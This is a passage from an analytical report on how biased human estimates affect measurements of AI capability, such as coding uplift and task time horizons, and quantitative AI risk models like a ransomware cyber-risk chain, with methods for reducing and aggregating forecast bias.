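This estimate barely changes with how easily extra code can substitute for other research work. If substitution is hard, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so they must be coding about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code, and the time they save multiplies total output by 2.75. If substitution is easy, they will have moved time towards coding, so coding 4.8 times as fast is enough, and total output rises by a factor of 2.91.

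The result is much more sensitive to how useful the extra code is and to β. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, although they were slower. The difference could have been chance, but it shows how someone counting lines could mistake a slowdown for a gain. Kwa tries dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, which gives 4.4. The divisor is a shaky estimate, from the same trial, of how much longer AI-assisted code is. The table shows the simple formula's results for the eightfold and 4.4-fold increases at three values of β.

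| Share of time on code before AI (β) | 8 times as much useful code | 4.4 times as much useful code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.9x | 1.6x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 2.1x |
| 70% | 4.3x | 2.8x |

Kwa used 50% because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable. The calculation therefore starts with a measurement but depends on a human estimate partway through.

He thinks verbosity explains only part of the growth. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times, even though AI was already writing most of it at the start. But researchers may also write code they barely need, or spend more time coding because it has become fun. His central estimate is 2.5x from coding tools alone, which lies between Redwood Research's 1.55x and the staff's 4x. Under Redwood Research's formula, 2.5x would mean about 1.4x overall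 progress.

### Human durations in time horizons

Human estimates also enter measures that look purely mechanical. To calculate a time horizon, METR gives each task a human duration t, records whether the model succeeds, and fits the curve

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t)).

The numbers a and b describe the model. Its 50% horizon is the duration at which the curve passes through 50%, which is 2^(a/b).

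METR timed skilled people on most tasks in its original 2025 suite, and its staff estimated the times for the rest. Long tasks are the most likely to need an estimate, because a single attempt can take an expert several days. Outside testers of Mythos Preview faced this problem with an unpublished machine-learning task, where the model rediscovered four of the five key insights. The testers had timed people only on a simplified version, and from this they estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to come up with, test and implement those four insights.

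Anthropic also converts test scores into hours. It equates a fourfold speedup of a language-model training program with four to eight hours of human work. Mythos Preview made the program 52 times as fast, so an error in that conversion would hardly matter. Errors matter more when a score is near a threshold. The model passed 77% of the hard tests for a compiler it had to write, and Anthropic equates 90% with 40 hours of work. If 40 hours corresponded to 75% instead, the model would have met the 40-hour mark on that task too.

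Estimates for short tasks look decent where there are measurements to compare them with. In METR's first trial, forecasts of how long work would take without AI were nearly right on average, though their correlation with the actual times for individual tasks was only 0.59. In a study of 100,000 conversations, Anthropic had Claude estimate how long tasks would take a professional, and found the accuracy of its estimates promising on a set of software tasks with tracked times. But the tasks in METR's trial took two hours on average, and people may be worse at estimating tasks that take two weeks.

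Timing people does not remove every error. Developers in the trial dropped 11 tasks because they proved too hard, so some of the longest durations are missing from the data. Test suites that count only finished attempts have the same gap when people give up on a task.

### What happens if long tasks are overestimated?

Suppose a company's best model has a true horizon of 1 hour, and its successors reach 4 hours after eight months and 16 hours after 16 months, so the horizon doubles every four months. The table shows what an evaluator would report with three different errors in the human durations.

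| Error in the durations | Start | Month 8 | Month 16 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 h | 4 h | 16 h | 4 months |
| Every task 50% too long | 1.5 h | 6 h | 24 h | 4 months |
| Error grows from 0% at 1 hour to 50% at 16 hours | 1 h | 4.9 h | 24 h | 3.5 months |
| Only tasks over 8 hours are 50% too long | 1 h | 4 h | 24 h | 4 months, then 3.1 |

Overestimating every task's duration by the same percentage raises every time horizon by that percentage but doesn't change the doubling time. If the durations behind Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes were all 50% too long, the true horizon would be 2 hours and 4 minutes. At one doubling every four months, models would make up that difference in about ten weeks.

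An error that grows with task length also changes the trend. If the recorded duration is c·t^g, where t is the true duration, a true horizon H is recorded as c·H^g. If the true horizon doubles every D months, the recorded horizon doubles every D/g months. In the third example, g is 1.15, so a true doubling time of 4 months appears as about 3.5 months. The formula is exact for this kind of error because the fitted curve depends on the logarithm of duration, which the error only shifts and stretches.

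The last row is the most misleading. Progress seems to accelerate in the second half because the newest model's horizon falls among tasks whose durations are overstated. The real fit uses all tasks at once, so the jump would be more gradual than in the table. The apparent acceleration would also end once all new models were in that range, if the error stayed at 50%. Forecasters of time horizons, such as the LEAP panel, have to predict the recorded figure, including any such errors.

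### Does the planning fallacy apply?

People often underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average and took 56.

If the people who estimate durations for AI tests did the same, their errors would be the opposite of those in the table, and progress would look slower than it was. Suppose they estimated one-hour tasks correctly but put 16-hour tasks at two-thirds of their true length, with the error growing steadily in between. The last model's recorded horizon would then be 10.7 hours instead of 16, and the doubling time would be 4.7 months instead of four.

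An evaluator who estimates the length of a test task is usually judging someone else's work. Buehler and his colleagues found that people tend to overestimate how long others will take. Someone planning their own work pictures the steps going well, wants to be done and forgets earlier delays. An outsider has less of a stake in the work and no detailed plan to be optimistic about. The usual advice to add a margin to every time estimate could therefore make an evaluator's estimates less accurate.

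The planning fallacy doesn't always appear, even when people estimate their own work. On average, METR's developers did not underestimate how long their tasks would take without AI, probably because the tasks were short and they knew the code well. They did underestimate the time when they could use AI, which was less familiar and often failed. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor suggested, and someone who assumes the first suggestion will work leaves no time to try others.

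People who write a test task may also underestimate how long it takes, because they already know the solution and can easily forget how long someone else would spend looking for it.

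## What do biased inputs do to a quantitative AI risk assessment?

A quantitative risk assessment multiplies many human estimates together, so small errors in the inputs can produce a large error in the result. The error is largest when the estimates are all too high or all too low, as they may be if everyone saw the same numbers before answering.

### From judgments to expected harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by governments. The model they describe in most detail covers criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized companies, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. It has three stages:

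1. The researchers estimated the yearly damage without useful help from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and their own judgment. This is the baseline.
2. Experts estimated how each part of the calculation would change if the criminals had AI of a given ability.
3. A simulation picked a value for each part from the range an expert thought plausible and multiplied the values. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible harm.

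The formula is

yearly harm = number of groups × attacks per group × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

For the baseline, this gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million. The chance of success is itself a product, because the model assumes that attackers must complete every one of these steps:

| Step | Baseline chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| Break in through a software flaw | 60% |
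| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find the important systems | 85% |
| Spread through the network | 65% |
| Collect the data | 90% |
| Control the malware remotely | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Encrypt the systems | 80% |
| All nine | 6.4% |

Every estimate is a multiple of five percentage points. If experts also round to the nearest five percentage points, their estimates can miss a real effect of AI. Suppose AI raised the chance of success at each of the five hardest steps by two percentage points. Attacks would then succeed 7.5% of the time, which is 17% more often, but the experts would round each step back to its baseline and report no uplift.

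The $102 million also understates the expected harm, because it multiplies the most likely values instead of the averages. The researchers thought that there were most likely 10 criminal groups, but that there could plausibly be as few as 1 or as many as 40. For quantities like this, their simulation uses a curve with the average

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6.

If 1 and 40 were the limits, the average would be 13.5 groups. Doing the same for the number of attacks and the damage raises the total to about $180 million, even though the best guesses haven't changed.

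### How errors multiply

The effect of bias is easier to see in a shorter chain. Suppose a catastrophe requires five steps, each with a 12% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded.

| Estimate for each step | Chance of all five | Compared with the true value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12% (true value) | 1 in 40,000 | |
| 10% (rounded down) | 1 in 100,000 | 60% lower |
| 15% (a shared anchor adds a quarter) | 1 in 13,000 | 3 times as high |

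Each rounded estimate is only two percentage points too low, which few reviewers would question. But a regulator who tolerates a risk of 1 in 50,000 would wrongly accept the project. In general, if each of n estimates is wrong by a factor of k in the same direction, their product is wrong by a factor of kⁿ. With five estimates, a factor of 10/12 becomes 0.40 and a factor of 1.25 becomes 3.05.

Independent errors do less harm than shared ones because some of them cancel. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.25. The product of five estimates is then wrong by a factor of 1.25 in 62.5% of cases, by 1.95 in 31%, and by 3.05 in 6%. If a shared anchor pushes all five estimates the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 3.05 every time.

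Most real cases lie somewhere in between. If the logarithm of each estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the logarithm of the product has an error with standard deviation

σ√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

If a risk estimate multiplies five inputs, each with a standard deviation of σ on a log scale, the log of the product has a standard deviation of 2.2σ when the errors are independent, 3.9σ when their correlation is 0.5, and 5σ when they are identical. The product is therefore less certain than any one input, even when the errors are independent.

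In the ransomware baseline, two rounding errors partly cancel. To estimate the number of criminal groups, Murray and colleagues began with 700 affiliates, who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that a third were groups of the right size, that 40% of those targeted the right companies, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through software flaws. Without rounding, this gives 10.8 groups. They rounded a third of 700 down to 200 and the final 9.3 up to 10, so their result is only 8% too low.

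A rounded figure caused a bigger problem in one of their estimates of the number of attacks. Historical records suggested about 35 successful break-ins per group each year. The researchers divided this by a success rate of roughly 10% to get 350 attempts. But the success rate in their model is 6.4%, and 350 attempts at that rate produce only about 22 successes. They settled on 200 attempts mainly by considering how much work ten people could handle, so the discrepancy may not have affected the final figure much.

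Comparing the result with an independent total can catch some errors of this kind. The baseline implies about $20 million a year in ransoms for the ten groups. If all of the roughly 3,000 people involved in such attacks earned at the same rate, they would collect $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This check covers only the ransom, which is a fifth of the damage in the model, and no such total exists for attacks that use future AI.

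### Chains that fit the world badly

Multiplying the estimates for each step gives the right answer only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose an attack has two steps, and attackers complete each one 90% of the time against the half of companies with weak defences and 10% of the time against the half with strong defences. The average chance for each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The true chance of completing both is (0.9² + 0.1²)/2, or 41%, because attackers who pass the first step have usually found a weak company. Murray and colleagues therefore asked experts for the chance of each step given success in the previous one. An expert who overlooked that condition would make the total too low.

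Including an unnecessary step also makes the estimated chance of success too low. Some ransomware gangs now steal data without encrypting anything, so they don't need the ninth step in the table. Removing it raises the estimate from 6.4% to 8%.

An expert's errors can be correlated across steps too, since someone who overestimates one step may overestimate them all. Suppose half of the experts give each of five steps a probability of 8% and the other half give 16%. The average for each step is 12%, and multiplying those averages gives an overall risk of about 1 in 40,000. Multiplying each expert's own estimates and then averaging the results gives about 1 in 18,500, which is more than twice as high.

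The ransomware simulation takes the second approach, drawing all its values from one expert at a time. This shows how far the experts' overall views differ, but it can't correct an error they all share.

### What the nine experts did

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to estimate the uplift from AI, and nine agreed. They worked only on the ransomware model for smaller companies. They gave estimates privately, discussed them in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then gave a second set. For each estimate, they stated a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range.

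The researchers described the AI's capability using tasks from two sets of hacking tests. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. For each task, experts assumed that criminals had an AI that could solve it and all the easier ones, then made an estimate for each of ten parts of the risk model. There were five tasks of increasing difficulty, so each round required 50 estimates.

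To save time, the researchers didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success, which fixes the uplift at zero for four of the nine steps. The resulting error is limited, because even if AI made all four certain to succeed, the chance of a successful attack would rise by only 71%.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. One likely reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no obvious upper limit. An anchor could therefore distort a quantity far more than a probability. If AI made every step in the table certain, the harm would rise by a factor of about 16, but an expert could enter any number for the growth in attackers.

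Murray and colleagues also tested whether experts expressed more uncertainty, by giving wider plausible ranges, when their best guesses were further from the group average. The correlation for each expert ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore gave narrow ranges even when they were far from their colleagues. They may still have been right, since the whole group could have been far from the truth.

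One expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, which the researchers took as a sign that the expert had ignored the baseline. Taken literally, the answer means AI would cut that part of the risk by two-thirds. One such answer can noticeably shift the average of a group of nine. If the baseline were 10 and eight experts said 12, a ninth who said 3.3 would lower the average uplift from 20% to about 10%.

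Another expert gave identical estimates for all five tasks on one part of the model. This could reflect anchoring on the first answer, fatigue after dozens of similar questions, or a considered view. In the workshop, some participants argued that a lack of technical skill isn't what keeps people out of the ransomware business. The LockBit gang, for example, had required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin. An expert who agreed could reasonably expect that better hacking tools wouldn't change the number of attackers.

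Seeing all the tasks together may have influenced the other experts in the opposite direction. Murray and colleagues suspect it encouraged them to raise their estimates steadily from the easiest task to the hardest. An expert who thought only the last task mattered might still have felt they should raise their estimates somewhat for the middle ones.

### Does a baseline inform or anchor?

Experts need a baseline to estimate a change. Without one, they might disagree about how many ransomware gangs exist today, and their answers would reflect that disagreement as well as their views on AI. The baseline figures also contain evidence, so moving an estimate towards them isn't necessarily an error.

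But the experts may have stayed too close to the baseline, which would make the estimated uplift too small. The study can't show whether this happened, because it had no comparison group that estimated uplift without seeing a baseline. The expert who went below the baseline shows only that one person didn't follow it on one question.

Varying the baseline at random would be less helpful for detecting anchoring here than in ordinary anchoring experiments. Suppose half of the experts read that there are 10 criminal groups and estimate that there would be 12 with AI, while the other half read that there are 20 and estimate 24. The anchoring index would be (24 − 12)/(20 − 10) = 1.2, which looks like extreme anchoring. Yet both halves expect AI to increase the number by 20%, so their answers are consistent.

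A better experiment would ask half the participants to estimate the number of groups with and without AI before seeing any baseline, and show the other half the baseline first. If the second half reported smaller percentage increases, the baseline would probably be lowering their estimates. Nine people are far too few for this experiment.

Murray and colleagues worry about anchoring in a different group, the specialists who reviewed their finished baselines. Each baseline had one reviewer, and the researchers usually accepted any corrections, but the reviewers may have stayed too close to the figures they were shown. The researchers suggest having many experts build their own models and then agree on one, although this would take more resources.

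An error in the baseline can also indirectly affect the uplift estimate. The language models used as additional estimators repeatedly gave the high baseline as a reason to expect little help from AI. If attackers already break in 60% of the time, AI can improve their chances by a factor of about 1.7 at most. If the true figure is 40%, the maximum is 2.5, and an estimator who trusts the 60% figure will expect too little uplift.

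### How the language models' estimates compared

Murray and colleagues repeated the exercise with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructing it to answer as five specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

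These differences compound. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was more than ten times as large. If both sides agreed on every probability, a 54% reduction in each of the other three factors (groups, attacks and damage) would be enough to produce a tenfold gap.

The close agreement on probabilities is weaker support than it looks, because the language model also received the baselines and the same anchor could have kept both sets of answers close. The disagreement on quantities doesn't show which set was biased either, because nobody knows the correct uplift.

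In the other eight scenarios, the researchers used only the language model's estimates. In two of them, espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, the results implied that the best AI of the time would reduce the harm. The explanation the model generated was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that the model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which alone can lower the average. If the best guess stays at 10 but the range narrows from 1 to 40 down to 5 to 15, the average falls from 13.5 to 10, which lowers the estimated harm by about a quarter.

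For ransomware attacks on smaller companies, the simulation based on the language model estimated the yearly harm with late-2025 AI at between about $9 million and $1.7 billion. A shared bias that tripled the result would be hard to notice in a range that wide.

### When the condition arrives early

Estimates of uplift are conditional on AI having a particular ability, so a risk assessment also needs a forecast of when AI will have it, and an error in that forecast can affect the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but testing indicated that a model had already reached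 it by the time the study came out.

Suppose an analyst had given the capability a 10% chance of existing that year. The combined risk would have been

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.3% = 0.42%.

Once the capability exists, the same experts' estimates imply 1.5%, more than three times as much, so the total can be badly out of date even if nobody changes their mind about biology.

The risk may not have risen fivefold when the model passed the test. The experts may have imagined a world some years away, with other advances too. A model that scores well may also help a would-be attacker less than they assumed. The result shows that they misjudged the pace of AI, but not whether 1.5% was too high or too low.

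### What if the calculation is wrong?

So far, the errors have been in the inputs. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the whole argument behind a calculation may be flawed. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the probability on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

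P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A).

In their example, a report's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a mistake in the report would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

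The chance of a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and transcription.

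"Probing the Improbable" makes the chance of a flaw in a risk assessment easier to judge by dividing it into three questions: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. In an AI risk assessment, a missing route to catastrophe would be a fault in the model, and a misplaced decimal would be a fault in the calculation.

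For moderate risks, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But a one-in-a-billion estimate can fall very little but rise a great deal, so the adjustment matters most for very small probabilities. It might change a 10% estimate only to 10.001%.

By this argument, rounding matters less in the five-step chain. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the chain leaves out something important, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then about 1 in 1,900, or 21 times the calculated 1 in 40,000. Rounding every step from 12% to 10% lowers the overall estimate by less than 3%, because nearly all the risk comes from the possible omission.

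However, the 5% and the 1% are also human judgments, based on even less data than the steps in the chain. If the right probability of a flaw is 10% instead of 5%, the total nearly doubles. Someone who wants a project stopped could also choose figures that make any reassuring calculation look worthless. Ord and colleagues recommend supporting a conclusion with a second, independent argument, because the chance that both fail is lower than the chance that either one does. A second risk model helps less if it uses the same experts or baseline as the first.

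### What risk modellers have not settled

Nuclear engineers have multiplied probabilities along chains of failures since at least the 1970s. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 experts in 2026, explain why this method is harder to apply to AI. The method assumes that analysts can list most of the ways a system might fail, but general-purpose AI operates in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to inspect, and people may not recognize its failures.

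The workshop report lists open questions about how to structure a risk model, how much of the possible harm to cover, how to elicit and combine evidence, how to validate the result, and who should maintain it. More data would answer some of these questions, but others involve disagreements about concepts or a lack of suitable institutions. Several of the report's authors also worked on the cyber study, so the report isn't an independent assessment of that approach.

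Modellers can reduce one source of error with a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which probabilities depend on which others. It can represent how a successful break-in makes the next step more likely, which simpler models often miss. But Jackson and colleagues say it is already difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from experts. Every extra dependency requires another estimate, so a more realistic model may contain more bias.

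Another proposal is to sort risks into broad bands instead of assigning exact probabilities, with the assumptions written beside them. This conveys more honestly how little anyone knows. The effect of a small bias then depends on where the band boundaries are, since it can move a risk near a boundary into a different band but may have no visible effect on other risks.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but think the figures can help with comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. Comparisons are safer because a bias that multiplies every scenario by the same amount doesn't change their order. But a bias in each step compounds, so it affects scenarios with more steps more. If experts overestimate each step by 10%, the total for a three-step attack is 33% too high, while the total for a nine-step attack is 136% too high. The more elaborate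 attack could then rank first merely because the model divides it into more steps.

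## Which methods reduce these biases?

Biases enter a risk assessment when people state their estimates, and they can grow when analysts combine those estimates. Some methods reduce bias at each stage, but researchers have measured their effects almost entirely on topics other than AI. The table ranks the main methods by how strong the evidence is that they make estimates more accurate.

| Method | Problem it targets | Best evidence | Effect | Tested on AI questions? |
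| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An hour of training in probability | Overconfidence, neglect of base rates | Randomised experiment over four years | Brier scores 6–12% better | No |
| Adjusting a person's answers until they are consistent | Contradictory answers | Mathematical proof and experiments | Always some gain, often small | No |
| Reciprocal scoring | Careless answers to questions nobody can score yet | Randomised experiment with 1,284 people | About as accurate as scoring against outcomes | No |
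| Considering the opposite | One-sided evidence | Experiments with two guesses per person | Average of the two guesses improves | No |
| Bounds before a best guess | Anchoring on the best guess | Three randomised experiments with 550 people | Errors about 8% smaller, mostly not significant | No |
| Private estimates before and after discussion | Anchoring on colleagues | Long use in other fields | Hard to separate from second thoughts | Used, but without a comparison group |
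| Hiding earlier estimates | Anchoring on published numbers | Indirect, from anchoring experiments | Unknown | No |
| Warning a language model about bias | Rounding, anchoring | 100 questions put to four models | No detectable gain | Only on mixed topics |

Randomly assigning people to different question formats isn't in the table because it reveals a framing effect without making anyone's answer more accurate.

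### Training and second thoughts

The Good Judgment Project tested training in the geopolitical tournament whose forecasts Friedman and colleagues later rounded. It randomly assigned volunteers to a training group or a control group, and those who returned the next year stayed in the same group. The training took no more than an hour and taught people to start from base rates, change their minds in proportion to the evidence, average independent sources and watch for common biases.

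In the first year, this training improved Brier scores by 10%, and a different course on thinking through scenarios improved them by 11%. Later versions improved them by 12%, 6% and 7%. A 10% improvement would lower the average untrained individual's Brier score in Friedman and colleagues' data from 0.189 to 0.170. The results cover only people who forecast more than 30 questions in a year, so an hour of training might help less for someone who answers a single survey.

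Unlike training, a previous year in the tournament did not make people significantly more accurate than newcomers. Organizers of a repeated panel such as LEAP therefore can't assume that its members will improve just by taking part.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked the principles they had used for each forecast. They were more accurate when they had compared the event with similar past events. The principles were not assigned at random, so the questions on which forecasters made these comparisons may have been easier. Past rates of improvement are an obvious comparison for AI benchmarks, but there is no such record for human extinction. Two forecasters can also pick different comparisons and both claim to be using base rates.

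Asking people to argue against themselves works better than telling them about a bias, which seems to do little. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people made an estimate, imagined it was wrong, thought about why, and estimated again. The average of their two guesses was more accurate than the average of two guesses made without this instruction.

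The instruction probably helps because it makes people use different evidence for their second guess. If two guesses have equally large random errors with a correlation of r, the mean squared error of their average is (1 + r)/2 times that of a single guess. Averaging therefore removes 5% of the squared error when the correlation is 0.9 and 25% when it is 0.5. Averaging does not reduce an error that affects both guesses equally.

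A question can also prompt people to consider the opposite. In a study by Williams and Mandel, people judged probabilities more accurately when the question mentioned both possibilities ("how likely is this to happen rather than not happen?"). An AI survey could easily adopt this wording, although the benefit may not extend to very unlikely events.

### Private estimates and discussion

If experts begin with a discussion, the first number anyone mentions can anchor the other experts' estimates. Suppose four experts believe that a risk is 5%, and a fifth opens the meeting by saying 20%. If the other four move 36% of the way towards that figure, as the wheel of fortune's anchoring index would suggest, they will each say 10.4%. The group's average will be 12.3%, compared with 8% if everyone had written down an answer before the discussion.

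In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts first research the question and answer it alone, so that their initial estimates aren't anchored to each other's. They then discuss the group's answers and privately answer again, and a coordinator combines the second set of answers. Murray and colleagues used much the same sequence for their cyber-risk model.

Discussion can correct a misreading or bring up a fact that only one person knew, but it can also spread an error. Keeping the answers people gave before the discussion shows how much they changed them afterwards. If the second answers are more accurate, the discussion may not be the reason, because people may improve simply by thinking again. A good experiment would have a comparison group that answers twice without discussion.

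### Should people give bounds before a best guess?

IDEA also asks experts for the lowest and highest plausible values before their best guess, so that they think about extreme cases before they have a number to anchor on. Mandel and colleagues noted that nobody seemed to have tested whether this order makes best guesses more accurate, so they ran three experiments.

Adults in the United States and Canada estimated percentages, such as the share of a person's bones that are in the head. Half gave their best guess first. The other half gave a lower bound, an upper bound and their confidence in that range before the best guess. The table shows how far the best guesses were from the truth on average, in percentage points.

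| Experiment | People analysed | Best guess first | Best guess last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | 179 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| 1b | 217 | 21.6 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 154 | 21.5 | 20.1 |

The experiments included nine comparisons across three types of question, and only one of the comparisons was statistically significant. Mandel and colleagues conclude that the supposed benefit deserves scepticism.

That conclusion is fair about any large benefit, but all nine comparisons favoured giving the bounds first. If the two groups in each experiment were about the same size, errors across the three experiments were 1.7 points smaller when the bounds came first, with a standard error of about 0.5. Chance would rarely produce such a difference. However, the researchers excluded many people with incomplete or contradictory answers after assigning them to groups, so the remaining groups may not have been comparable.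 Giving the bounds first probably does no harm and may help slightly.

The order made no difference to overconfidence. The researchers stretched or shrank each person's range to represent 80% confidence, using

lower bound = B − (B − L) × 80/C

and the matching formula for the upper bound, where B is the best guess, L the lowest plausible value and C the stated confidence in per cent. Someone who is 60% sure that a number lies between 10 and 20, with a best guess of 12, gets a range of about 9 to 23. These adjusted ranges should have contained the truth 80% of the time, but they did so only 62–67% of the time.

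### Ratios, several formats and hidden numbers

Some people may find it easier to compare two risks than to give a probability for either. In a ratio judgment, an expert estimates how many times more likely one outcome is than another, and an analyst calculates probabilities from these ratios. If A is twice as likely as B, B is three times as likely as C, and exactly one of the three must happen, the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* cites earlier research in favour of this method, but in its own experiment, ratio judgments were about as overconfident as direct estimates.

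Ratios may still be useful for AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed its survey of the public, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction fell by a factor of 600,000, but its ratio to the median for all causes barely changed. However, turning a ratio such as "AI is half of the total extinction risk" into a probability still requires an estimate of the total.

If the right format is unknown, researchers can use several and report how much the answers differ. Randomly assigning participants to formats is enough to measure the average difference. To measure how the format affects individuals, *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) had each participant answer two sets of questions in both formats, with three other surveys in between. People are less likely to anchor on answers they have half forgotten than on answers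 they gave a minute earlier.

Response options can also be anchors. *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2019) proposes asking a person for several predictions of the same quantity at once, instead of probabilities for values the researcher has picked. The spread of the predictions partly reveals how uncertain the person is.

The most direct remedy for the suspected anchoring from the XPT's briefing is to hide earlier estimates until participants have recorded a first answer. Participants would then read what Toby Ord and others had estimated and answer again, and the change would show how much the briefing's numbers mattered. Figures that participants already remembered could still influence the first answer, and many AI experts know Ord's 10%.

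None of these techniques solves the problem of eliciting very small probabilities. Risk ladders can correct gross overestimates of familiar hazards but may also anchor people. After the tournament, the institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed finding and validating better ways to elicit low probabilities as a future research topic.

### Combining five forecasts

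Analysts can also try to correct estimates after collecting them. Suppose five people estimate the chance that an AI catastrophe first happens before 2050, the chance that it first happens between 2050 and 2100, and the total chance by 2100. They have also answered test questions with known outcomes.

| Person | Before 2050 | 2050–2100 | By 2100 | Brier score on test questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
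| A | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.25 |
| B | 1% | 1% | 2% | 0.20 |
| C | 2% | 3% | 5% | 0.15 |
| D | 5% | 7% | 10% | 0.15 |
| E | 20% | 26% | 40% | 0.20 |

The same five people can support very different headlines about the risk by 2100:

| Method | Group estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | 11.6% |
| Median | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised by 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Weighted by test score | 8.1% |
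| Weighted by coherence | 3.0% |

The **median** ignores how extreme E's estimate is, so it would stay at 5% even if E said 99%. This protects against stray answers but discards information if E has good reasons for the estimate.

To calculate the **geometric mean of odds**, the analyst converts each probability to log-odds, averages them and converts the average back to a probability. Every answer counts, but E has less influence here than on the mean. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% would still determine the result regardless of the others.

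**Extremising** moves the group forecast away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1, here 1.5. As with the economic forecasters, people with different evidence may each be rightly cautious, and averaging their forecasts doesn't remove that caution.

But this correction treats 50% as the natural starting point, which makes little sense for a rare catastrophe. Suppose everyone started from a base rate of 1% and moved up because of evidence about AI. Extremising should then move the group's estimate further above 1%, to 12.9% instead of 1.5%. The same correction can therefore raise or lower the estimate, depending on the base rate people started from.

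**Weighting by test score** gives more influence to people who did well on the test questions. In the example, each weight is 0.25 minus the person's Brier score, so A, who did no better than answering 50% every time, gets no weight. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu find that accurate forecasters tend to remain accurate, which supports using this method for questions like those in the test.

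It would probably have changed little in the XPT. A weighted average equals the ordinary average plus

Cov(w, x)/w̄,

where w is a person's weight, x their estimate, w̄ the average weight and Cov the covariance. Accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of long-term risks, so weights based directly on that accuracy would leave the average almost unchanged.

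### Does consistency indicate accuracy?

**Weighting by coherence** gives more influence to people whose answers obey the rules of probability, so it doesn't require test questions. In the example, the first two probabilities should add up to the third, but E's first two add up to 46% and E's third is 40%.

Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, measure incoherence by finding the nearest consistent set of answers. For E, that is 18%, 24% and 42%. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the original answers and y₁, y₂ and y₃ the consistent ones, incoherence is

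ι = √[(p₁ − y₁)² + (p₂ − y₂)² + (p₃ − y₃)²].

This gives 0.035 for E. One formula for the weight is ((ι_max − ι)/ι_max)^β, where ι is a person's incoherence and ι_max is the highest in the group. A larger β penalises incoherence more. With β = 1, E gets no weight, B and C get full weight, and A gets five-sixths.

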